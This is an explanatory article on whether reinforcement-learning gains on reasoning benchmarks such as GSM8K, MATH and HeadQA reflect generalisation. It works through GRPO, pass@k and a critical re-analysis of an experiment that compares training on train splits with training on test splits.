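# Whether reinforcement-learning gains on reasoning benchmarks reflect generalisation

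## Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems and what a held-out test shows

In reinforcement learning (RL), a system acts, a signal scores the result, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use RL heavily to improve performance on problems whose answers a computer can check, especially in mathematics and programming. They usually report the improvement as a score on a benchmark, a fixed collection of problems with known answers. It is harder to tell whether a higher score reflects better reasoning that would carry over to problems outside the benchmark. The answer depends on how people build benchmarks, what RL does to a model, and what people mean by "generalisation".

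### Benchmarks and their splits

Many benchmarks have a train split, which developers may train on, and a test split, or held-out set, which they keep out of training and use only for scoring.

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school-level word problems, with roughly 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies each and 16 people share them equally, so each person gets 6. Solutions take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Cobbe and colleagues hired people to write the problems and avoided drawing many from one template, because a test problem that differs from a training problem only in its names and numbers is a weak test of generalisation.

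For the harder MATH dataset, described in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) collected 12,500 problems from American school competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. They labelled each problem with one of seven subjects and a difficulty level from 1 to 5. In one problem, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the task is to count the different groups of two he can choose. He can take two yellows (one way) or two different colours (six ways), so the answer is 7. Every solution ends with its final answer in a marked box, so a program can find the answer and compare it with the correct one.

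HeadQA, introduced by Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez (2019) as *HEAD-QA*, tests knowledge as much as reasoning. Its multiple-choice questions come from the exams for specialist posts in Spanish public healthcare, in medicine, nursing, pharmacology, psychology, biology and chemistry. One question asks for the antibiotic of choice against meningitis caused by a type of *Haemophilus influenzae* and offers gentamicin, erythromycin, ciprofloxacin and cefotaxime (the correct answer). The dataset has 2,657 training questions from the 2013 and 2014 exams, 1,366 from 2015 for development (choosing settings), and 2,742 from later exams for testing. *HEAD-QA v2* (Correa-Guillén, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares, 2025) has since extended the set to over 12,000 questions. The test questions have four options, so blind guessing scores about 25%, compared with close to zero on GSM8K and MATH.

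### Two ways to train on the same problems

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives the model a problem with a finished answer and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make that answer probable. The answer is divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the answer's next token. A token given probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss and a token given 0.1 adds about 2.3, so training mostly corrects the model where it gave the answer's next token a low probability.

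Including the worked steps in the training answers makes a large difference. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on full worked solutions, it solved 20.6% of GSM8K's test problems. When they trained it to output only the final answer, it solved 5.2%.

RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no worked solutions. The model writes its own attempt, and a program extracts the final answer and checks it, giving a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes the method as ordinary RL from human feedback with an answer check in place of the reward model, a second network trained to score answers. In *What Broke & Why*, a practical book on such training, Verma (2026) says that SFT teaches form, while RLVR teaches judgment against a program. Verma also calls GSM8K the "Hello-World of RLVR", the first exercise everyone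 tries.

In RLVR, the reference answer affects the model only through the checker's verdict. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* that because the attempts come from the model itself, they contain nothing useful about how to do better without the rewards, and each right-or-wrong reward supplies at most one bit of information. An SFT example supplies a whole solution but doesn't indicate which of its features matter.

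The checker also tests only the final answer, so flawed working that produces the right number earns full reward. How often that happens seems to depend on the benchmark. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, read through an RL-trained model's correct answers to problems it solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K there were 25 such problems, and for 23 of them at least one attempt contained sound reasoning. On AIME 2024, a much harder competition, the same was true for 4 out of 6. Some correct answers are therefore lucky, but luck does not account for most of the successes even on these rarely solved problems, where one would expect it most.

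### One GRPO step, with numbers

The usual algorithm for RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Older methods train a second network to estimate how well the model should do on a problem. GRPO drops that network and uses the model's average score on the problem as the baseline.

Take the cookie problem and let the model answer it five times, the number that Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, used in their experiments. Sampling has randomness in it, so the attempts differ. Suppose two of them are right:

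| Attempt | Final answer | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | +0.6 | +1.22 |
| 2 | 3 (counted one dozen per batch) | 0 | −0.4 | −0.82 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | +0.6 | +1.22 |
| 4 | 0.5 (forgot to turn dozens into cookies) | 0 | −0.4 | −0.82 |
| 5 | 12 (doubled the dozens twice) | 0 | −0.4 | −0.82 |

The average reward is 2/5 = 0.4. The standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards disagree, is √(0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 0.49. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation. GRPO then gives every token of an attempt that attempt's advantage and changes the parameters so that tokens with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative one less. A sensible first line in attempt 4 gets pushed down along with the mistake that follows it. Only over many attempts do the steps that tend to go with right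 answers come out ahead. (Common versions also limit how far one update can move the model and penalise drift away from a reference copy of it.)

The advantages depend on how rare right answers are. If one answer in five is right, it gets an advantage of +2.0 and each wrong answer gets −0.5. If four are right, the wrong one gets −2.0.

If all five attempts are right, every reward equals the average of 1, so every advantage is zero. The advantages are also zero if all five are wrong. In both cases, the problem contributes no learning signal at that step. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove a more general result in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. For right-or-wrong rewards, the update from one problem equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards times the difference between the average direction that favours the right attempts and the average direction that favours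 the wrong ones. This multiplier is largest when the group is evenly split and zero when it is unanimous.

Unanimous groups are common. If the model solves a problem with probability *p* and makes *G* attempts, the chance of a unanimous group is *p*^*G* + (1 − *p*)^*G*. With five attempts, that is about 6% for *p* = 0.5 and 59% for *p* = 0.9. Bay and Yearick computed the rate for Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, and got 44% at a group size of eight. One remedy is to discard these groups and keep sampling until the batch contains only mixed ones. In *DAPO* (2025), a modified GRPO from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, adding this step to a version that already had several other changes raised a model's score on AIME 2024 from 42% to 50%.

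So GRPO learns from problems that the model solves some of the time. It learns nothing from a problem that the model always solves, and it can't learn from one that the model always fails until an attempt succeeds.

### pass@1 and pass@k

Because a model's attempts at a problem vary, "the model solves this problem" needs a definition. pass@1, which is what most people mean by accuracy, is the chance that one sampled answer is correct, averaged over the benchmark's problems. RLVR with a plain 0-or-1 reward trains the model to maximise pass@1 on the training problems. pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct.

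Drawing exactly *k* answers and checking whether any is correct gives a noisy estimate of pass@k. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) proposed drawing a larger number *n*, counting the correct ones *c*, and computing the share of all possible groups of *k* that contain at least one correct answer. This share is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The five cookie attempts give a pass@1 of 0.4. For pass@2, three of the ten possible pairs consist of two failures, so the estimate is 0.7. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − pass@1)² is biased, and here it gives 0.64.

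The code-writing model in that 2021 paper solved 28.8% of its programming tasks with one sample and 70.2% with a hundred. Yue and colleagues extended the measure from code to mathematics. They interpret pass@1 as average performance and pass@k at large *k* as coverage, the range of problems that the model can solve at all. Coverage can shrink even as average performance improves. As Cobbe and colleagues kept fine-tuning their model on GSM8K, its accuracy with a single guess continued to rise, but its success rate with a hundred guesses fell because the model grew overconfident and its attempts became less varied.

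### Why people trust held-out accuracy

A held-out test can show whether a model has only memorised its training problems. A program that stores every question in HeadQA's train split with its answer, and guesses at anything else, would score 100% on the training questions and about 25% on the test questions. The ordinary generalisation gap, which is accuracy on the training problems minus accuracy on unseen ones, would be about 75 points. A model that had learned the pharmacology would do about as well on both splits.

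If the test problems are a fair sample from the same source as the training problems, and nothing in training depended on the test problems, then test accuracy is an unbiased estimate of accuracy on that whole source.

A small gap is not enough on its own, because an untrained model that guesses on every problem also has a gap of about zero. People also want to see high accuracy on unseen problems and, if the claim concerns the training, higher accuracy than the starting model had. In *DeepSeekMath*, for example, the RL-trained model scored 88.2% on GSM8K and 51.7% on MATH, but the starting model already scored 82.9% and 46.8%, so RL accounts for roughly five points on each.

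The argument also assumes that the model has not seen the test problems. It fails if the starting model's training text included those problems or close copies of them, or if the train split contains near-duplicates of them.

### Four things that "generalisation" can mean

Even a clean held-out test supports only a claim about problems like those it contains. People use "generalisation" for at least four such claims, and evidence for one may give no support to another.

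The weakest claim of generalisation is success on new problems from the same source, usually called in-distribution generalisation. If a model is trained on GSM8K's train split and scored on its test split, the test problems have new stories and numbers, but they come from the same project and have the same style and level of arithmetic. A stronger claim is that training carries over to harder problems, say from MATH's level 1 to its level 5, where a solution may need a plan and not just a longer calculation. Another is that it carries over to other subjects, such as from algebra to geometry or from mathematics to medicine. A further claim is that the model can follow changed rules. For example, if the prompt states that addition now comes before multiplication, 2 + 3 × 4 is 20, but a model that still applies the usual order from its training answers 14.

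The last three are out-of-distribution tests, a label that means little unless we know how, and how much, the test problems differ from the training problems. *DeepSeekMath* counts every benchmark other than GSM8K and MATH as out-of-domain, and its RL-trained model also improved on these out-of-domain benchmarks. On CMATH, a set of Chinese school problems, it rose from 84.6% to 88.8%. This shows transfer across languages, but only within school mathematics, so it is little evidence of transfer to medicine or to problems with altered rules.

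A standard test split measures the first kind but not the other three. For a long time this limit seemed acceptable, because the split reliably identified models that could not solve new problems from the same source, and such models had plainly not learned much.

Chen and colleagues found that models trained by RL on a benchmark's train split score almost as high on its test split as models trained on the test split itself. They concluded that such benchmarks no longer measure generalisation, but the gap would also be small if the models trained on the train split had generalised well.

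## Comparing training on the train split with training on the test split

In the experiment behind that conclusion, the experimenter applies the same RL to two copies of one starting model, then scores both on the benchmark's test split. The train-split model practises on the train split, and the test-split model, which Chen and colleagues call the Oracle, practises on the test split. Training on test problems would normally spoil the score, but here it is deliberate, because the experiment measures how much a model gains from practising on the problems it will face.

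Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had already used half of this design, training on the test split. In *TTRL*, they developed a way to run RL on test problems without the answers, by rewarding each attempt that agrees with the model's own most common answer. They also ran RL on the same problems with the correct answers, as a ceiling for their method. They called the result "RL (leakage)" and remarked that researchers rarely study it. On MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH's test split, their method came close to the ceiling. Chen and colleagues compared the ceiling with a model trained on the train split.

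### How to run it

The starting models are Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, open-weight models with about 3 and 7 billion parameters that Alibaba had already tuned to follow instructions. The benchmarks are GSM8K, MATH, HeadQA and DeepScaler. DeepScaler contains about 40,000 mathematics problems from competitions such as AIME and AMC and from existing problem sets.

The RL algorithm is GRPO, run with the open-source package EasyR1. For each problem, the model writes five answers of at most 4,096 tokens. The temperature is 1.0 and top-p is 0.99, so the model samples from its own probabilities almost unchanged. The learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter change, is 10⁻⁶, with the AdamW optimiser, a weight decay of 0.01 and a batch size of 16. The KL coefficient, which sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference copy, is 0.01. Training lasts five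 epochs, or passes over the problems, and the experimenters keep the checkpoint with the best validation score. The whole run fits on one server with four A100 GPUs.

Chen and colleagues score a model by sampling answers to the whole test split ten times and reporting the average pass@1 with a 95% confidence interval.

The paper omits some details needed to repeat the experiment. It does not identify the problems used for validation. If they were the test problems, the train-split model also got some help from the test split through the choice of checkpoint. The paper does not give the sizes of the test splits either. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) answer "yes" to the question about split statistics in the accompanying *Responsible NLP Checklist*, but the passages they cite list only whole datasets. The MATH test split probably has 500 problems, presumably MATH-500. An earlier version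 of the paper gave single scores without intervals, and all twelve MATH scores were multiples of 0.2 points, which would be very unlikely with the official 5,000 problems. DeepScaler is harder to rebuild because Chen and colleagues describe it as an in-house compilation and do not say how they split it.

### The Oracle Performance Gap

Chen and colleagues summarise each pair of models in one number, the Oracle Performance Gap (OPG):

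OPG = (test-split model's accuracy − train-split model's accuracy) ÷ test-split model's accuracy

Both accuracies are pass@1 on the test split. On GSM8K, the 7B model trained on the test split scored 91.87%, and the one trained on the train split scored 91.72%. Dividing the 0.15-point difference by 91.87 gives an OPG of 0.16%. GSM8K's released test split has 1,319 problems, so the model trained on them answered only about two more correctly. The starting model scored 88.40%, so RL on either split raised accuracy by more than three points.

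The other results look similar. The four middle columns show accuracy after RL on 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the train split.

| Benchmark | Model | Starting model | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% | Test-split model | OPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 3B | 62.20 | 63.88 | 65.18 | 64.84 | 64.62 | 64.62 | 0.00% |
| MATH | 7B | 68.80 | 73.64 | 73.28 | 73.04 | 74.04 | 74.00 | −0.05% |
| GSM8K | 3B | 83.02 | 82.95 | 83.93 | 86.93 | 87.04 | 87.98 | 1.07% |
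| GSM8K | 7B | 88.40 | 88.76 | 89.58 | 91.14 | 91.72 | 91.87 | 0.16% |
| DeepScaler | 3B | 33.38 | 34.12 | 32.68 | 35.75 | 35.22 | 34.95 | −0.77% |
| DeepScaler | 7B | 35.70 | 42.05 | 42.09 | 42.84 | 42.36 | 42.64 | 0.66% |
| HeadQA | 3B | 54.96 | 62.98 | 65.90 | 67.16 | 67.24 | 67.57 | 0.49% |
| HeadQA | 7B | 52.24 | 72.94 | 72.90 | 74.39 | 75.20 | 75.60 | 0.53% |

The trained models' scores have confidence intervals of ±0.3 to ±1.25 points, so most of these gaps are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. In the earlier version by Chen and colleagues, the 7B train-split model on DeepScaler beat the test-split model by more than two points, for an OPG of −5.07%. Averaging over ten runs removed this anomaly from the final version.

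On HeadQA, the 7B model starts with a lower score than the 3B model, which is strange because larger models of the same family usually know more medicine. After RL on only a tenth of the train split (about 270 questions, if the authors used the official split), the 7B model gains over 20 points. A few hundred exam questions can hardly teach that much pharmacology, so some of the gain probably comes from the model learning to format its answers so that the checker can read them.

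Chen and colleagues ran the smaller training sets to rule out one explanation of the vanishing gap, that the train-split model might catch up simply because the train split is often much larger than the test split. They report that OPG stays low at every size. That is fair for MATH, where a tenth of the data already gives nearly the full score, but not for GSM8K. The 3B model trained on a tenth of the GSM8K data did no better than the starting model, and the formula gives an OPG of 5.7%. With a fifth of the data, OPG is still 4.6%.

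### Other algorithms, models and subjects

The final version of the paper adds checks with DAPO instead of GRPO, with Meta's Llama-3-8B as the starting model, and on three more question sets. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several passages, MedQA questions come from medical exams, and LogiQA questions test logical reasoning about short texts. For DAPO, Chen and colleagues report the gap in points, and the OPG values here are calculated from their scores.

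| Benchmark | RL algorithm or starting model | Train-split model | Test-split model | OPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | DAPO (model not named) | 86.40 | 86.90 | 0.58% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3-8B | 87.45 | 88.40 | 1.07% |
| MATH | Llama-3-8B | 43.75 | 43.82 | 0.16% |
| DeepScaler | DAPO (model not named) | 43.85 | 44.20 | 0.79% |
| DeepScaler | Llama-3-8B | 20.73 | 20.82 | 0.43% |
| HeadQA | DAPO (model not named) | 67.10 | 67.78 | 1.00% |
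| HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 77.85 | 78.05 | 0.26% |
| HotpotQA | Llama-3-8B | 78.22 | 78.45 | 0.29% |
| MedQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 78.60 | 79.00 | 0.51% |
| MedQA | Llama-3-8B | 83.02 | 83.53 | 0.61% |
| LogiQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.33 | 71.11 | 1.10% |
| LogiQA | Llama-3-8B | 76.48 | 77.19 | 0.92% |

These tables omit starting scores, which weakens them considerably. If neither training run changed the model's score, OPG would be close to zero for a reason unrelated to benchmarks or generalisation. Llama-3-8B scores 43.75% and 43.82% on MATH, for example, but a reader cannot tell whether RL added ten points or none. The DAPO rows may also come from different models, since their scores resemble those of the 3B model under GRPO on GSM8K and HeadQA, but those of the 7B model on DeepScaler. If all three rows came from the 7B model, DAPO would have left it two points worse on GSM8K than it started.

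A starting score taken from another source would not be enough either. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the accuracies in several RL papers with those from official releases and standardised evaluations, and found discrepancies. They argue that an RL-trained model should at least beat the starting model with good prompting, which requires no training. The starting score in an OPG table is useful only if it comes from the same prompt, answer checker and sampling settings as the other two scores.

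Chen and colleagues also varied the strength of the drift penalty (the KL coefficient) and the sampling settings at evaluation. When the KL coefficient rose from 0.001 to 0.05, OPG fell from 1.58% to 0.28% on MATH and from 0.82% to 0.25% on GSM8K. A looser penalty plausibly leaves more room for fitting individual problems, but four values this small are weak evidence. With other temperatures and top-p values, OPG ranged from 0.27% to 0.36% on GSM8K and from 1.06% to 1.36% on MATH.

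The test-split model is ahead in all 24 comparisons from these additional checks, by at most 1.2 points. The comparisons aren't all independent, because the decoding checks reuse models that were already trained. Still, training on the test problems seems to help a little.

### The contrast with supervised fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues also tested SFT in place of RL and found a large gap. They take this as a sign that the benchmarks can in principle expose poor generalisation but fail to do so for RL. On their project page, they call the SFT gap "expected".

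They trained three SFT models for each starting model and benchmark: one on the train split's plain question–answer pairs, one on train-split problems with worked solutions written by a teacher model, and one on the test split.

| Benchmark | Model | Starting model | SFT, plain answers | SFT, worked solutions | SFT, test split | Reported OPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 3B | 62.20 | 17.20 | 31.02 | 40.00 | 22.45% |
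| MATH | 7B | 68.80 | 23.60 | 42.00 | 64.20 | 34.58% |
| GSM8K | 3B | 83.02 | 16.83 | 64.82 | 68.05 | 4.75% |
| GSM8K | 7B | 88.40 | 19.71 | 75.36 | 79.04 | 4.66% |
| DeepScaler | 3B | 33.38 | 8.51 | 22.57 | 27.03 | 16.50% |
| DeepScaler | 7B | 35.70 | 12.57 | 23.51 | 36.76 | 36.04% |
| HeadQA | 3B | 54.96 | 10.45 | 41.22 | 54.96 | 25.00% |
| HeadQA | 7B | 52.24 | 12.80 | 35.52 | 52.24 | 32.01% |

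The paper defines OPG using the model trained on the ordinary train split, but its reported percentages can be reproduced only from the scores in the worked-solutions column. With plain answers, OPG would lie between 57% and 81%. Using worked solutions favours SFT and is probably sensible, since a model trained to give answers immediately stops working through the problem. But the paper does not say whether the test-split SFT model was trained on worked solutions or plain answers, so the two models in each ratio may differ in more than the split.

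A bigger worry is that SFT made almost every model worse. Of the 24 SFT scores, 21 are below the starting score, two are equal to it, and only one is higher (the 7B model trained on DeepScaler's test split). On HeadQA, SFT on plain answers produced scores of 10% and 13%, well below the 25% expected from blind guessing. A lack of medical knowledge can't explain scores below chance, so the models must often have failed to produce an answer the checker accepted.

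So the SFT gap is between two damaged models, and it may mainly reflect which one training damaged more. The reported settings support this. Chen and colleagues give a batch size of 512 for SFT, against 16 for RL, with the same learning rate and five epochs. That means five updates in total on a test split of 500 problems, and about 75 on MATH's official train split of 7,500. If each update makes an already well-tuned model worse, then the test-split model scores higher because it was updated fewer times, whether or not it learned anything about the test problems.

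The numbers don't quite fit this explanation either. Five updates at such a small learning rate should hardly change a model, yet the 3B model fell from 62% to 40% on MATH. Perhaps the batch size is a misprint, or the SFT models were evaluated differently. On HeadQA, the test-split scores equal the starting scores to two decimal places at both model sizes. If training had changed nothing, the scores could be close, but averages over ten sampled runs would not normally match this closely at both sizes, so this looks more like a copying error. The SFT scores probably still come from single runs. All 18 are the same in the final version of the paper as in the earlier one, though they now have confidence intervals, whereas nearly all the RL scores changed when they were averaged over ten runs.

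Even if every number is right, the test-split SFT model's score is a poor upper bound. A model that had memorised the test answers would score near 100%, but the 3B model scored 40% on the MATH problems it had just trained on.

Other work suggests that training settings strongly affect such comparisons. *OraclePhys* (2026), a study of fine-tuning for structural mechanics, compared SFT on correct rankings with GRPO on the scores of the model's sampled rankings. With each method's standard settings, the results differed by 0.087. Matching the number of steps, the learning rate and the reuse of data left a difference of 0.026 between the two update rules, so about 70% of the original gap came from these settings. In *BeyondBench* (2025), a program generated 66,000 training problems and a separate set of test problems of the same kinds. Qwen2.5-7B reached 57.4% on the test problems after SFT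 and 56.2% after GRPO. SFT with enough suitable data can evidently generalise to new problems from the same source about as well as RL.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence that SFT and RL respond differently to test problems in the training data. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by SFT on worked solutions, with and without half the questions from six hard benchmarks. Including those questions raised average pass@1 from 38.41% to 47.23%. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average rose from 33.25% to 40.68%. Here both SFT models had improved greatly on the starting model, which makes the comparison informative. Chen and colleagues are probably right that SFT benefits more than RL from training on test problems, but their own SFT table supports this only weakly.

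### Two readings of a gap near zero

Chen and colleagues interpret a large OPG as a sign that a benchmark tests generalisation effectively, because its test problems contain something that a model can't learn from the train split. They take a gap near zero to indicate "structural redundancy", meaning that the test split repeats what is in the train split so closely that a model might succeed on it by simple pattern matching. They conclude that keeping test problems unseen is no longer enough. They put this more strongly in the earlier version of the paper, where they called unseen-ness "no longer a valid measure of generalization for RL". In the final version, they say that simple splitting may no longer discriminate well enough.

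The opposite interpretation is that the train-split model generalised. Practising on some grade-school word problems made it better at solving others, so it did almost as well on the test problems as a model trained on them. Similar scores on practised and new problems are not usually a sign that a test is flawed.

Redundancy in the benchmark does not easily explain the SFT contrast, because the benchmark is the same whichever training method is used. If MATH's test problems were close repeats of its training problems, SFT on the train split ought to work nearly as well as SFT on the test split, but the reported gap is 22% to 35%. If the repetition lies instead in the solution methods, which RL picks up and SFT on fixed texts does not, then RL is learning methods from some problems and applying them to others, which is what most people mean by in-distribution generalisation.

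The paper also has no direct evidence of redundancy between the splits, since Chen and colleagues infer it from OPG itself and do not count near-duplicates. The MATH results are evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, in which the model memorises answers to training problems and reuses them on near copies. A random tenth of the train split should contain far fewer near copies of the test problems, yet the 7B model trained on that tenth reached 73.64%, against 74.04% with the full split.

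The two models may have similar scores partly because neither memorised much. The test-split model is meant to give an upper bound on what memorising the test could achieve, but the 7B model solves only 74% of the MATH problems it trained on and 43% of those in DeepScaler. Five epochs of RL may therefore store few answers.

Chen and colleagues have other reasons for doubting the benchmarks. They report that a gap returns when they train on one difficulty level at a time, and that RL-trained models do badly on distant topics and on problems with altered rules. Those results concern kinds of generalisation other than success on new problems from the same source.

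### Why the number cannot decide between them

The paper says that the ordinary generalisation gap measures overfitting, while OPG measures how well the test set discriminates. In the simplest case, however, the numerator of OPG equals the ordinary gap on average.

Suppose that someone draws two sets of *n* problems at random from one source and calls them A, the train split, and B, the test split. Write acc(A→B) for the accuracy on B of a model trained on A. The numerator of OPG is then

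acc(B→B) − acc(A→B).

A and B have the same size and come from the same source, so swapping their names makes no difference on average. A model trained on B and scored on B does as well, on average, as a model trained on A and scored on A. Writing E for the average over random draws of the two sets and over the randomness in training,

E[acc(B→B)] = E[acc(A→A)].

Substituting this into the numerator gives

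E[numerator] = E[acc(A→A)] − E[acc(A→B)].

The right-hand side is the train-split model's ordinary generalisation gap. The argument assumes that both models use the same training settings and the same rule for choosing checkpoints, and that B isn't used when training on A. It makes no other assumptions about the model, the algorithm or the problems.

The ordinary gap can be near zero for different reasons. If a starting model solves 60% of the problems in some source, RL might teach it a method that works throughout the source, so that it solves 90% of both A and B. The model might also reach 90% on both by only memorising A, if every problem in B has a near copy in A. Or the training might do nothing, leaving the model at 60% on both. The expected OPG is zero in all three cases. The third can be identified by comparison with the starting score, but no combination of these accuracies distinguishes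 the first from the second. That requires information about the problems or a test on other problems.

A large gap is more informative than a small one. If the model memorised A, and B contained no near copies of A's problems, it would score 90% on A and 60% on B, and OPG would be about 33%. OPG is therefore useful for detecting training that fits particular problems and teaches the model nothing about the rest.

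The equal sizes matter, and in practice the splits are rarely equal. If the train split has *m* problems and the test split only *n*, the numerator has two parts:

E[numerator] = (generalisation gap after training on *n* problems) − (extra accuracy on unseen problems from training on *m* instead of *n*).

The GSM8K runs give a rough estimate of both parts. A fifth of the train split is about 1,500 problems, close to the 1,319 in the test split, so with the same batch size and number of epochs, the number of updates is also similar. The 7B model trained on that fifth scored 89.58%, 2.29 points below the one trained on the test split. Training on the whole train split added 2.14 points, leaving a gap of 0.15 points, which is the numerator of the reported OPG of 0.16%. For the 3B model, the gap was 4.05 points with similar amounts of training data, and training on the whole train split reduced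 it by 3.11 points to 0.94.

On GSM8K, the gap between training on the train split and training on the test split disappears largely because two effects cancel out. At similar sizes, training on the test problems gave a clear advantage, contrary to the paper's statement that seeing them offers none. The full train split made up for this by having five times as many problems. These results rest on one training run per condition, and training on several random subsets of exactly 1,319 problems would give a firmer estimate. On MATH, where a tenth of the train split outnumbers the 500 test problems, the corresponding gaps are under one point, so the small gap there does not depend on a larger train split.

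### Longer training opens the ordinary gap

If the numerator of OPG is close to the ordinary gap, a natural check is to measure that gap directly, which doesn't require training on the test split. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), a separate group, Chen, Zheng and colleagues, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH's train split for 20 epochs, with eight attempts per problem. For the first five epochs, success on the training problems and pass@1 on MATH-500 rose together. After that, training success rose from 68.69% to 77.06%, while MATH-500 pass@1 stayed at about 72%.

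At epoch 5 the model did no better on its training problems than on unseen ones, but by epoch 20 it did about five points better. Given enough passes, RL can therefore fit its training problems in a way that does not carry over to new ones. The experiment with the two splits stops at five epochs, and in this run no gap had appeared by then. The starting model and settings differ, so a gap could appear at a different point, but a near-zero OPG after five epochs does not guarantee a near-zero OPG after twenty.

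In *RLoop* (2025), training reward also diverged from validation performance under standard RLVR. Between distant checkpoints, models lost the ability to solve up to 35% of the problems they had solved before, while learning to solve others. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) compared ordinary GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a variant that periodically reduces the weight changes to a single component. Ordinary GRPO earned much higher rewards on the training problems, but test accuracy was nearly the same. Some of what models learn through RL seems to help only on the training problems.

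### Replies and replications

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a reply to Chen and colleagues or independently repeated their full comparison. They note that their main experiments cover only the two Qwen models, and that the pattern might not hold in areas such as code generation.

The nearest independent check is the RL half of Wang and colleagues' contamination experiment. They started from models that had gone through SFT on clean data, then ran GRPO with or without half the questions from the six benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 39.72% with the benchmark questions and 40.53% without them, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 37.59% with them and 35.37% without. The effect changes sign between the models, and Wang and colleagues see no significant difference after this short training. This isn't a replication, because they mixed the test questions into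 a larger training set and did not train on them alone, but the result also suggests that a short RL run gains little from training on test questions.

Models trained on the two splits can differ even when their scores are equal, because RL leaves a trace of the individual training problems that accuracy barely shows. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests a way to identify which problems a model was trained on during RL. The method asks the model to solve a problem and then to solve it in a different way, and compares how the model's uncertainty rises and falls over the two answers. On problems from the RL training set, the model tends to repeat its original line of reasoning. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged over four sets of mathematics and logic problems, the method ranked a training problem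 above a new one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

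## Measuring the size of the gain and its error

OPG leaves out the starting score, so a value near zero may mean only that neither model improved much. To judge a gain, a reader needs to know how many points each run added and whether that increase is larger than the error in the scores.

### The share of gain recovered

A simple remedy is to divide one improvement by the other:

share of gain recovered = (train-split model's accuracy − starting accuracy) ÷ (test-split model's accuracy − starting accuracy)

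A share of 100% means that practice on the train split helps with the test problems as much as practice on the test problems themselves, and 0% means that it doesn't help at all. Chen and colleagues do not report this measure, so the shares below are new calculations from their final scores.

| Benchmark | Model | Gain from train split (points) | Gain from test split (points) | Share recovered | OPG | OPG at 0% recovered |
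|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 3B | 2.42 | 2.42 | 100% | 0.00% | 3.7% |
| MATH | 7B | 5.24 | 5.20 | 101% | −0.05% | 7.0% |
| GSM8K | 3B | 4.02 | 4.96 | 81% | 1.07% | 5.6% |
| GSM8K | 7B | 3.32 | 3.47 | 96% | 0.16% | 3.8% |
| DeepScaler | 3B | 1.84 | 1.57 | 117% | −0.77% | 4.5% |
| DeepScaler | 7B | 6.66 | 6.94 | 96% | 0.66% | 16.3% |
| HeadQA | 3B | 12.28 | 12.61 | 97% | 0.49% | 18.7% |
| HeadQA | 7B | 22.96 | 23.36 | 98% | 0.53% | 30.9% |

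The last column is the OPG that would have resulted if RL on the train split had left the model exactly where it started. It comes from writing OPG in another form:

OPG = (1 − share recovered) × (test-split model's gain ÷ test-split model's accuracy)

If the test-split model gained little, the second factor is small, so OPG is small regardless of how much the train-split model learned. On MATH, RL added only 2.4 points to the 3B model with either split, so OPG would have been only 3.7% even if training on the train split had added nothing. On GSM8K, the 3B train-split model missed almost a fifth of the available improvement, yet OPG was only 1.07%. HeadQA gives the clearest result, because OPG for the 7B model could have reached 31% but was 0.53%.

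The share becomes erratic when the gains are small. For the 3B model on DeepScaler, a one-point error in the train-split score would move the share by 64 percentage points, so its 117% share means very little. It makes sense to report the two gains in points next to the share.

### Whether the starting score is sound

Both gains are measured from the starting score. If a faulty prompt or answer checker makes that score too low, both gains grow by the same number of points and the share moves towards 100%.

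This may have happened on HeadQA, where the 7B model starts below the 3B model. If the 7B model had started at 70% with a suitable prompt, the gains would be 5.2 and 5.6 points, and the share would be 93%. If it had started at 74%, the gains would be 1.2 and 1.6 points, and the share would fall to 75%. The starting score therefore most needs checking on HeadQA, the benchmark with the most impressive gains.

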